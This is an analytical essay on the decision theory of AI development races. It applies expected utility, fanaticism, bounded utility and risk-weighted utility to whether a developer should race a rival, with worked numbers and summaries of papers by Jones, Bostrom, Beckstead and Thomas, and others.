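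If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen, because the profit from going further no longer justifies the risk. Suppose another year of progress would raise profits by 8% but carry a 10% risk of disaster. A firm whose rival had stopped would stop too. Knowing this, either firm can end the race by stopping first. Tan's players can't do this, because in his comparison, if one player doesn't deploy first, the rival does.

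The result can reverse when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops alone then loses ground to a rival that doesn't know about the stop, and both may race until there is a disaster. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

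Armstrong and colleagues found that information was harmful, but in their model the information is about how strong the rivals are, and nobody can respond to another's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped. A developer that holds back is therefore much more likely to make a rival more careful if the rival can verify its restraint.

### An experiment with volunteers

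In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analyzed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each running a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

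Unsafe choices put the winner at risk of a "setback" that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that varied between groups. The researchers had preregistered the predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice among gambles, would predict their behavior.

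Both predictions failed. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The standardized difference (Cohen's d, the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread among individuals) was −0.027, which is negligible. Someone who played Unsafe at the average rate in the 90% group and won had about an even chance of losing everything. The researchers later added a group with a maximum of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation from the other two groups. People therefore did respond somewhat to risk, but not to the difference between 60% and 90%, where the researchers had expected a response.

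The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers devised after seeing these results. The clearer pattern is that participants tended to copy their opponents. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. In another analysis that allowed each pair its own baseline, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both people were already inclined to take risks.

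The evidence about falling behind is weaker, and doesn't justify saying that it drives unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048), but this result was no longer significant when the analysis left out each person's first choice. Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

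A game like this can show that ordinary people will run large risks to win a race, and it gives some support to the idea that unsafe behavior spreads between competitors. But it can't be used to estimate how much danger racing adds at an AI company. The setback hit only the winner, so a player who held back was protected from the opponent's recklessness. Nobody would have that protection in a real catastrophe. Neither player could be the safer developer, because the same choices carried the same risk for both. The volunteers also had two minutes for each decision and £2 at stake. Executives at an AI company have far longer to think and colleagues who can object, but they also have investors to satisfy and a vastly larger prize to win.

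## Applying expected utility

Catastrophe scores 0 in the worked example, so only the safe wins add to an option's expected utility:

- Racing: 0.425 × 1 + 0.325 × 0.8 = 0.685
- Holding back: 0.09 × 1 + 0.63 × 0.8 = 0.594

So the developer should race. But if it valued the rival's safe win as highly as its own, racing's lead would shrink to 0.75 against 0.72. About two-thirds of the advantage of racing comes from the developer preferring its own future, and a third from making catastrophe less likely.

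### The condition for racing

To see what drives the answer, let p be the developer's chance of being first if it races and p0 its chance if it holds back. The two scores are then:

- Racing: p(1 − x − d) + (1 − p)v(1 − y − d)
- Holding back: p0(1 − x) + (1 − p0)v(1 − y)

Subtract the second from the first and put everything that contains d on the other side. Racing has the higher expected utility when

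(p − p0)[(1 − x) − v(1 − y)] > d[p + (1 − p)v].

On the left, p − p0 is how much racing raises the developer's chance of being first. In the square brackets, 1 − x is the average value of the future if the developer is first, and v(1 − y) is its average value if the rival is first, both before counting the added danger from hurrying. So the left side is the gain from changing who wins. On the right, p + (1 − p)v is the average value of a safe win when the developer races, and d is the extra chance of losing that value because of the hurry. The condition counts only outcomes, so it gives no separate weight to harm done in order to win.

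With the example's numbers, the gain is 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.56) = 0.136 and the loss is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, so the difference is 0.091, as before.

A forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, has a similar condition for moving money from safety to speed. The proportional fall in the chance that one's own AI is safe, divided by the proportional rise in the chance of winning, has to be smaller than the proportional loss if the rival wins instead. In the worked example that loss is 0.34/0.90, or about 38%. A small push that made the developer 10% likelier to win would therefore justify making its AI up to 3.8% less likely to be safe. (This version ignores any effect on the rival's safety, so it is a little kinder to racing.)

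### Racing without being safer

The two sides of the condition are equal when x is 0.3275, so the developer breaks even when its own risk is about 33%. Since the rival's risk is 30%, under expected utility the developer should race even if it is no safer than its rival, or slightly more dangerous.

For a developer whose own risk is also 30%, racing scores 0.585 and holding back scores 0.574, so it races, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 30% to 35%. It accepts the extra risk because it prefers a safe win of its own to a safe win by the rival. That may be a good reason, for instance if the rival is a dictatorship, but it isn't the one safety-focused developers usually give. The rival can reason the same way, so two equally dangerous developers could agree on every probability, each score the other's safe win at 0.8, and each conclude that it should race.

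The break-even own risk depends heavily on v:

| Value of a rival's safe win (v) | Break-even own risk | Chance of catastrophe there if it races | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 29% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 48% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 63% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 66% | 36% |

When v is 1, the developer doesn't care who wins, and maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the chance of catastrophe. As v falls, the developer accepts more danger in order to win.

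### A future a hundred times better

Suppose the developer thinks its own future would be a hundred times as good as the rival's, so v is 0.01. Suppose its own risk is 90% and the rival's is 30%. Racing then has an expected utility of 0.02825 and holding back has one of 0.0163, so the developer should race.

Racing raises this developer's chance of winning safely from 1% to 2.5%, but cuts the chance that anyone wins safely from 64% to 35%. Racing still has the higher expected utility because the developer places so little value on a rival's safe win.

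*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines comparisons such as "a hundred times as good" by the gambles they would justify. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and extinction is better than the other future for certain. On that definition, a developer with v = 0.01 regards a guaranteed safe win by its rival as no better than a 1% chance of its own safe win and a 99% chance of catastrophe. Anyone who prefers the guaranteed win has a higher v, however strongly they feel about their vision of the future. Much of the recklessness is therefore already in the utilities before the developer multiplies them by probabilities.

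The best argument for setting v that low comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. In *Better Futures* (2025), he suggests that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving future would probably be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. A developer that expected to achieve the best feasible future, and its rival to achieve an ordinary one, might conclude that v was below 0.1.

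However, MacAskill's estimate covers surviving futures in general, including the developer's own. If both developers would probably reach a tenth of what was possible, v is close to 1. MacAskill also thinks we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. A developer confident enough to set v at 0.01 would be making roughly that mistake.

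Some models of international competition set v very low without such an argument. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats decisive defeat by a rival state as no better than nuclear war or an AI takeover, which amounts to setting v to 0. It concedes that this is probably unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI.

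Roussel and colleagues' model scores losing a winner-takes-all race at 0 and catastrophe at −C. If we rescale it so that catastrophe is 0 and winning is 1, v becomes C/(1 + C). For a state to pause even while an evenly matched rival races, C must be about 8.9, which gives a v of about 0.9. For v to be 0.01, C would have to be about 0.01, meaning that extinction was barely worse than coming second.

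The rule gives even stranger results if v is slightly negative. At v = −0.1, a developer following it would race even if it were certain that its own AI would cause a catastrophe, because extinction would prevent the rival's victory.

### Bostrom's 97%

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arrives at a similarly high threshold without a rival or a grand vision of the future. He considers only people alive now and starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

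(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, the more common comparison, because everyone alive will otherwise die anyway. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the status quo as safe. But a surgical patient consents, whereas a developer would be deciding for billions of people who hadn't. The arithmetic also gives the same result for a 97% chance that everybody dies and for the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. I doubt many supporters of the surgery would accept the second.

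The 97% limit also assumes a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom assumes instead that safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting is usually better if the initial risk is high, though typically for less than ten years. In many cases he favors moving quickly until the capability exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

### Fanaticism

Expected utility theory also allows the developer to think its own future a million or a trillion times better, not just a hundred. In the worked example, however large that multiple is, the break-even own risk never rises above 93.75%, because beyond that point hurrying would reduce the developer's own chance of a safe win. Other gambles have no such ceiling. If utility has no upper limit, a big enough prize can justify giving up a near-certain good future for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a better one. Philosophers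 call this view fanaticism. It holds that for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, some prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the guarantee.

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) starts with a donor who has $2,000. The donor can give it to a malaria charity, which would certainly save one life, or to research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Maximizing expected value favors the research, even if the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

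Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. His distrust is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to the intuitions of developers who dismiss a small chance of disaster.

One of his arguments, which he credits to Nicholas Beckstead, proceeds by small steps. It starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives is surely better. A slightly lower chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still, and so on. After about 4.6 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below 1%, and further trades can make it as low as we like. If every trade is an improvement, the final gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

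Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, set out the three ways to respond, all of which are hard to accept. We can accept the long shot, which they call recklessness. We can be timid, and at some point refuse to give up even a tiny amount of probability for a vastly larger prize, as someone who caps utility would. Or we can deny that "better than" is transitive, so that a series of improvements may not lead to something better than the starting point.

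Wilkinson's other arguments are that rejecting fanaticism has odd consequences. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, someone who rejects it will sometimes need arbitrarily precise probabilities, because a tiny change in them can alter which option is right. The right choice may also depend on events they can't affect. In Wilkinson's version of an old objection, someone deciding between two gambles today might first have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt.

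Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that separability, the principle behind this seemingly decisive objection to the anti-fanatic, causes trouble for fanatics too. Separability says that adding the same unaffected lives elsewhere never changes which of two options is better. Russell considers a lottery, W, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip creates 2 happy lives, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer each time, so W is clearly better than either. By separability, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

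Russell then links the lotteries with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. Each still has the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. So two copies of W would have to be better than something identical in every case, which is impossible.

A fanatic can restrict separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and Russell shows that restricted principles can still support fanaticism. But the restriction makes it less clear why anyone should trust the principle in the remaining cases. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks every consistent view is very strange.

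### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid entirely

Choices about existential risk usually shift probability between outcomes that are possible either way, rather than setting a certainty against a tiny chance. Racing, for example, shifts the probabilities by a few percentage points. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that anyone who objects to fanaticism should also object to giving unlimited weight to such small shifts, and should sometimes prefer a sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, whatever is at stake.

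He proves that this more general objection conflicts with three very plausible principles: preferences shouldn't run in a circle, a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, and any outcome could be made better or worse.

The conflict arises if someone always prefers a sure improvement, such as twenty extra happy years for one person, to avoiding a one-in-a-thousand chance of any loss, however large. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely scenarios, and this person is offered a trade that adds one improvement in every scenario but removes a thousand improvements from scenario 1. They accept, because the loss has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. They then accept the same trade for scenario 2, scenario 3 and so on. After a thousand trades, every scenario has gained and lost a thousand improvements, so the person is back where they started, even though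 they strictly preferred making each trade to refusing it.

That is a serious problem for a policy of never letting small probabilities decide a choice, but it doesn't make fanaticism compulsory. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible moderate views, and that fanatics face the more general difficulties too. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most thoroughgoing versions of both fanaticism and its opposite. If he is right, a developer that stakes everything on a small chance of an extremely good future can't claim that rationality required it to.

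### Repeated gambles

The worked example treats the race as a single event, but a developer may have to take a new risk with each generation of AI. If each generation carries an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe through fourteen generations is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%.

Expected utility can handle this if the developer counts the benefit of winning only once. A single 5% risk is worth taking if success makes the future more than about 5.3% better, since 1/0.95 is 1.053. All fourteen are worth taking if the survivors' future is more than 2.05 times as good. A developer that judges each release separately can go wrong by counting the same benefit every time. Suppose that winning the whole race would make the future 20% better. That would justify one 5% risk, but taking all fourteen leaves an expected value of 0.49 × 1.2, or about 0.59 of what the developer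 had at the start.

The 49% figure also assumes that the risks are independent. If they all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a particular safety method works, surviving the first release is good evidence that the rest will be safe too, and the chance of surviving all fourteen could be as high as 95%. But more capable systems may fail in new ways, so a developer shouldn't rely too heavily on its record of safe releases.

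Even when the gains do compound, the results can be alarming. The economist Tyler Cowen once asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, provided the two Earths didn't interact. Each round multiplies expected value by 1.02, so someone who maximizes expected value should keep playing. After ten rounds, there is about a 1 in 840 chance that 1,024 Earths exist, and otherwise nothing is left. A forum post defending the bet, *flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad*, argues that much depends on what it means to double everything one values. For someone who would value a second Earth less than the first, creating one wouldn't double the total value.

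A traditional argument for maximizing expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run, because gains and losses average out over many independent gambles. Bradley Monton, a philosopher who opposes fanaticism, objects that we live only once and don't face enough gambles for them to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so the averaging can happen across all of them. This reply works for charitable donations, where one donor's failure leaves the others free to succeed, but not for human extinction, because if one developer's gamble caused it, nobody would be left to take the gambles that could offset the loss.

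## Putting an upper limit on utility

A developer can keep the expected utility rule and still refuse the most extreme gambles by putting an upper limit on utility, so that even an enormous prize can justify only a limited amount of risk.

To see what a cap does, we have to distinguish the amount of good in a future, V, from its utility, u(V). V might be the number of happy lives or the number of years that civilization lasts. The developer multiplies u(V) by probabilities. Until now, a developer with v = 0.01 thought its own future had a hundred times the utility of its rival's. From here on, v = 0.01 means that the developer thinks its own future contains a hundred times as much good, and the difference in utility may be far smaller.

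### The largest acceptable risk

Leave the rival out for a moment. Suppose the developer can have a safe future for certain, or take a gamble that ends in catastrophe with probability x and otherwise produces a future with utility u(V). Catastrophe scores 0, so the gamble has the higher expected utility if

(1 − x) × u(V) > u(safe),

which means that x must be below 1 − u(safe)/u(V). Since u(V) can't exceed the maximum, u(max), the developer should refuse any gamble whose chance of catastrophe is above

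1 − u(safe)/u(max).

If the safe future already has 90% of the maximum utility, nothing could justify risking it at more than 10%.

A simple function with a cap is u(V) = V/(V + k). It approaches 1 as V grows, and reaches one half when V equals k. If the safe future has a V of 1, these are the largest acceptable risks for prizes of different sizes:

| Amount of good if the gamble succeeds | No cap, u(V) = V | k = 1 | k = 0.1 |
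|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 45% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 99% | 49.5% | 9.0% |
| Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 50% | 9.1% |

With k at 0.1, increasing the prize from ten times the safe future to infinitely many times adds less than one percentage point to the acceptable risk. But a cap doesn't guarantee caution, because the acceptable risk depends on how close the safe future already is to the cap. If k were 100, the safe future would have only about 1% of the maximum utility, and a developer could accept a 99% chance of catastrophe for a large enough prize.

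### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used standard economic estimates to work out how close that might be. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures how good a year of someone's life is by their consumption, c, meaning what they spend on goods and services. The average American's consumption today counts as 1. The utility of a year is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ).

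Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. Gamma (γ) sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. The constant ū is added to make being alive better than being dead, which has a utility of 0. When γ is exactly 1, the formula becomes ū + log c (log utility), and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so there is no cap. When γ is greater than 1, the term containing c is negative and shrinks toward zero as people get richer, so utility approaches ū but never passes it. For example, when γ is 2, u(c) is ū − 1/c.

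Jones estimates ū from the value that Americans put on staying alive. A year of life is worth around $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. If γ is 2, this means ū is 7 and today's utility is 6. An average American already has six-sevenths of the highest possible utility, and so shouldn't accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death for any amount of wealth.

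In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year it runs. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best for everyone, chooses when to switch it off. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. The planner should keep the AI running until that ratio reaches ten, when the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction equals the gain from 10% more consumption.

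With log utility, the value of life rises so slowly that it reaches ten only when consumption is 55 times as high. That takes 40 years, by which time the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. When γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. When γ is 3, the accumulated risk is 2%.

The 33% depends heavily on the assumed annual risk, though. If the AI carried a 2% risk per year, the planner should stop once a year of life was worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six, so the planner would never switch the AI on, even with log utility. Jones says he made up both the 1% and the 2%.

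### Infinite wealth and longer lives

His second model replaces the annual risk with a single one, which the planner either takes or refuses. If the planner refuses, consumption grows by 2% a year as usual. In the most extreme version, successful AI produces a "singularity" that makes everyone's consumption infinite at once. For γ above 1, the largest acceptable risk is then

1/[1 + (γ − 1)L] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1)g/r],

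where L is the value of a year of life (6), g is ordinary growth (2%) and r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, including the chance that people die of ordinary causes (also 2%).

With γ at 2, the left-hand fraction is 1/7, which is the distance between today's utility and the cap. The right-hand fraction is 1/2, because people would move closer to the cap without AI, just by getting richer in the normal way. Multiplying them gives 1/14, or 7.1%. These are the limits Jones calculates for this and other cases:

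| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it's a good reason to doubt log utility for gains this large. He told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity". That is nearly true if γ is 2 or 3, but badly wrong if utility is close to logarithmic.

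The jump in the right-hand column occurs because Jones caps the utility of each year of life but not the number of years. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and the extra years count in full. Even if additional wealth had no value, the longer lives would justify a 25% risk of extinction.

The contrast grows when the planner cares more about the future. When Jones lowers the discount rate, with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI only makes people rich, because the planner loses more from extinction. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

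Bostrom's 97% has the same source, since it is 1 minus 40 years divided by 1,400. If 40 more years gave a person half the maximum utility possible from a life of any length, the 97% would drop to about 49%. Bostrom considers diminishing returns to extra years and finds that high risks are often still worth taking. So a developer that claims to have bounded utility hasn't told us much until it says whether the cap applies to wealth, years of life or the whole future.

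Jones's figures also depend on whose utility he measures. With γ at 2, someone living on a quarter of average American consumption has a utility of 3 out of a possible 7, and by the simple formula would accept up to a 57% risk for unlimited wealth. Jones points out that poorer people have more reason to gamble. However, the function also implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, which is absurd, so it isn't safe to use far from the incomes he fitted it to.

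He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. Those people should set their limits lower. His planner has no rival, so if the planner refuses the gamble, nobody takes it.

### How the choice of zero changes the limit

A later economics paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), reaches much more cautious conclusions. It also uses CRRA utility and a benevolent planner, and it assumes a 3% discount rate and AI that raises growth to 30% a year. The planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction with log utility, but only 0.28% with γ at 1.5 and about 0.001% with γ at 2. Growiec and Prettner consider a γ of 1.5 realistic and conclude that the planner would almost always avoid such AI unless it was nearly certain to be safe.

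With γ at 2, Growiec and Prettner's limit is thousands of times lower than Jones's, mostly because they set the zero point of utility differently. Jones chooses his constant to match the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner give zero utility to a life at bare subsistence, the minimum a person needs to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. When γ is 2, this puts their utility within about 0.002% of the limit, so consuming more could add almost nothing.

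People in rich countries live far above subsistence, but not 47,000 times above it. If the ratio were 100, the same formulas would give a limit of about 6% for γ = 1.5 and 0.5% for γ = 2. These limits are still low, but for a developer that thought AI had a 3% chance of causing extinction, the two ratios would lead to opposite recommendations at γ = 1.5.

Growiec and Prettner add a warning that also applies to Jones. Economists estimate γ mainly from ordinary choices, such as how people spread their spending over time or how much risk they take with their income. Nobody knows whether the same value is right for deciding how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Growiec and Prettner also suspect that the decision will fall to political leaders and heads of AI companies whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk.

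Being close to the cap is also a reason to spend heavily on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, sets γ at 2, ignores future generations and starts from the $10 million value that US agencies typically put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In a July 2025 presentation, Jones reported 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and how far money could reduce it. The best level of spending averaged about 8% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones listed how to think about competition and race dynamics as an open question.

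### What a cap does to the race

In a race, the cap works mainly by bringing the value of a rival's safe win closer to that of the developer's own. Suppose the rival's safe future contains 1 unit of good and the developer's contains 100. Without a cap, v, the ratio of the two values, is 0.01, and the developer should race unless its own risk is above 93%. With the cap at k = 0.1, the two futures have utilities of 0.909 and 0.999, so v rises to 0.91 and the developer's break-even risk falls to 24%.

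If both futures are even closer to the cap, v might be 0.95, and the break-even own risk would be 21%. At a v of 1, the break-even risk is 17.5%, as before. Only the chance of catastrophe then matters, so a developer can't justify extra risk by how good its plans for the future are.

The cap weakens the case for racing only when the rival's future is good too. If k is still 0.1, but the rival's safe future contains 0.01 units of good and the developer's contains 1, the developer's is still a hundred times as good, but v is now 0.1 and the break-even own risk is 86%. The cap shrinks differences between very good futures, but barely shrinks the difference between a good future and a dismal one. A developer that expects its rival to set up a permanent dictatorship will therefore race almost as readily with a cap as without one.

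A cap also doesn't favor holding back in general. In the worked example, the developer's own risk is 10%, well below all of these thresholds. With v at 0.95, racing scores 0.734 and holding back scores 0.689. The limit of 1 − u(safe)/u(max) doesn't apply here because the developer has no safe alternative, since humanity still faces a 28% chance of catastrophe if it holds back. A developer that was certain its rival would destroy the world should race if its own risk is below about 94%, with or without a cap.

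Bounded utility also takes away one motive for using extreme means, the belief that one's own future is incomparably better, but it leaves the motive of preventing a catastrophe. If sabotaging a dangerous rival would lower the total risk, the rule can still recommend it.

### Is the cap arbitrary?

An obvious objection is that nothing shows where the cap should be. The choice of k moved the acceptable risk from 50% to 9%, and with γ at 2, Growiec and Prettner's choice of zero moved it by a factor of thousands. A developer could therefore pick a high cap to justify racing or a low one to justify stopping.

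One reply is that utility just describes which gambles someone is willing to take, so a developer can find its cap by asking what risk of extinction it would accept for the best future imaginable. If the answer is 10%, the safe future has 90% of the maximum utility. This makes the cap less arbitrary, but also less useful as an argument. The developer finds the cap by deciding how much risk is acceptable, so it can't cite the cap as evidence that the risk is acceptable. It can still use the cap to keep its other choices consistent with that decision.

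Estimates like Jones's are better than a number chosen to suit the conclusion, because they start from outside evidence about what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death. But they measure what consumption is worth to individuals. A developer that cares about the number of future people, or how long civilization lasts, would need a different cap, which nobody has measured.

### When vast improvements hardly count

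Bounded utility is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, and *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* contains several cases meant to show how strange timidity is.

In one example, someone chooses between two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close enough to the cap, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years, so the first gamble is better.

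Another case starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A modified rescue has the same 10% chance of success, but 99% of successes save 10,000 people and the other 1% save only 999. That looks like a clear improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller one by one. After 1,000 changes in total, the rescue has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who thinks the value of saving 1,000 lives is within 1% of the cap must prefer the original rescue, and so must reject at least one of the improvements. With a higher cap, the same problem arises at larger numbers.

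The cap also makes the value of an action depend on distant events. If a great deal of good happened long ago in remote galaxies, the universe may already be near its maximum utility, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no utility. This is a more drastic form of the ancient Egypt objection. A developer could avoid it by applying the cap only to the part of the future it can affect, but Beckstead and Thomas note that other philosophers have found problems with that approach.

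These drawbacks are real, but an AI developer may not need to worry much about the strangest of them, which involve quantities nobody can picture and choices nobody faces. In the race, a cap on utility implies that a future a hundred times as good could not justify a near-certain chance of extinction, and most people would gladly accept that.

Unlimited utility also has absurd consequences, which Beckstead and Thomas count in favor of a cap. One comes from the St. Petersburg gamble, which is Russell's coin-flipping lottery with the prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on paid in units of utility instead of lives. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, but every actual prize is finite. Whatever you win, you should therefore want to swap it for a new ticket, even though you knew beforehand that your prize would be finite. A cap avoids this problem because the prizes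 can't keep doubling.

Infinite prizes cause similar trouble, because a fanatic should prefer any chance of an infinite prize to any guaranteed finite good. A developer that reasoned this way would have to give up a guaranteed good future for even a tiny chance that its AI could make happy lives last forever.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, gives a more relaxed response. He thinks decision theory is a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that we can set it aside when it gives bad results, as people have done for most of history. This is sensible advice in a thought experiment where the devil offers someone 10⁸⁰ years of life, but it is less helpful to an AI developer, who has to make a decision and may be tempted to set the theory aside whenever it recommends stopping.

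### Long shots and very bad futures

Bounded utility can also give extreme results where one might expect moderate ones. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* describes a utopia whose historians believe the past was good too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. The utopians can either modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good, or just a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, the world is so near the cap that helping everyone adds almost nothing, so helping a few people in the unlikely bad case may score higher. A cap therefore doesn't stop small probabilities from deciding a choice, and it can give more weight to unlikely cases in which the world is worse than it seems.

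Because some futures could be worse than extinction, utility may need a lower limit too. Without one, a tiny chance of sufficiently terrible suffering would outweigh every benefit AI could bring, and the upper limit would make this worse by preventing any benefit from growing to match. A lower limit would prevent this, but additional suffering would eventually count for little. Beckstead and Thomas find that especially hard to believe, since another year of misery doesn't seem any less bad because it follows many others. Near the lower limit, a developer would even choose a 50% chance of unimaginably more suffering over a 51% chance of less.

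## Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Bounded utility makes a developer cautious by limiting how much a very good future can count. A developer might also be cautious because it cares more about how badly things could go than about how well. Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates this attitude with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, because she would see 50 new species there on average, but Pettigrew thinks she could rationally prefer the first. Diminishing returns can't explain that preference, since she would enjoy the hundredth species as much as the first.

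The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility to make room for preferences like Sheila's. As Buchak (2023) explains in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, the chooser first ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best. She starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she will get at least that much. To this she adds each improvement, multiplied by a function, r, of the chance of getting at least that far. For three outcomes with utilities a, b and c, from worst to best, the total is

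a + r(chance of at least b) × (b − a) + r(chance of c) × (c − b).

The risk function, r, describes the chooser's attitude to risk. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as p, the probability, rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious chooser might use r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance a weight of 25%. Sheila would then value the second reserve at 25 birds, so she would go to the first.

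### Caution in the worked example

The worst outcome in the worked example is a catastrophe, at 0. A safe win for the rival improves on that by 0.8, and a safe win for the developer adds another 0.2. Racing gives a 75% chance that somebody wins safely and a 42.5% chance that the developer does. With r(p) = p², the scores are:

- Racing: 0.75² × 0.8 + 0.425² × 0.2 = 0.486
- Holding back: 0.72² × 0.8 + 0.09² × 0.2 = 0.416

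So the cautious developer races too. More caution wouldn't change this, because racing improves the chances of both avoiding catastrophe and getting the best outcome. In decision theory terms, racing *stochastically dominates* holding back, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of utility and more likely to reach some levels.

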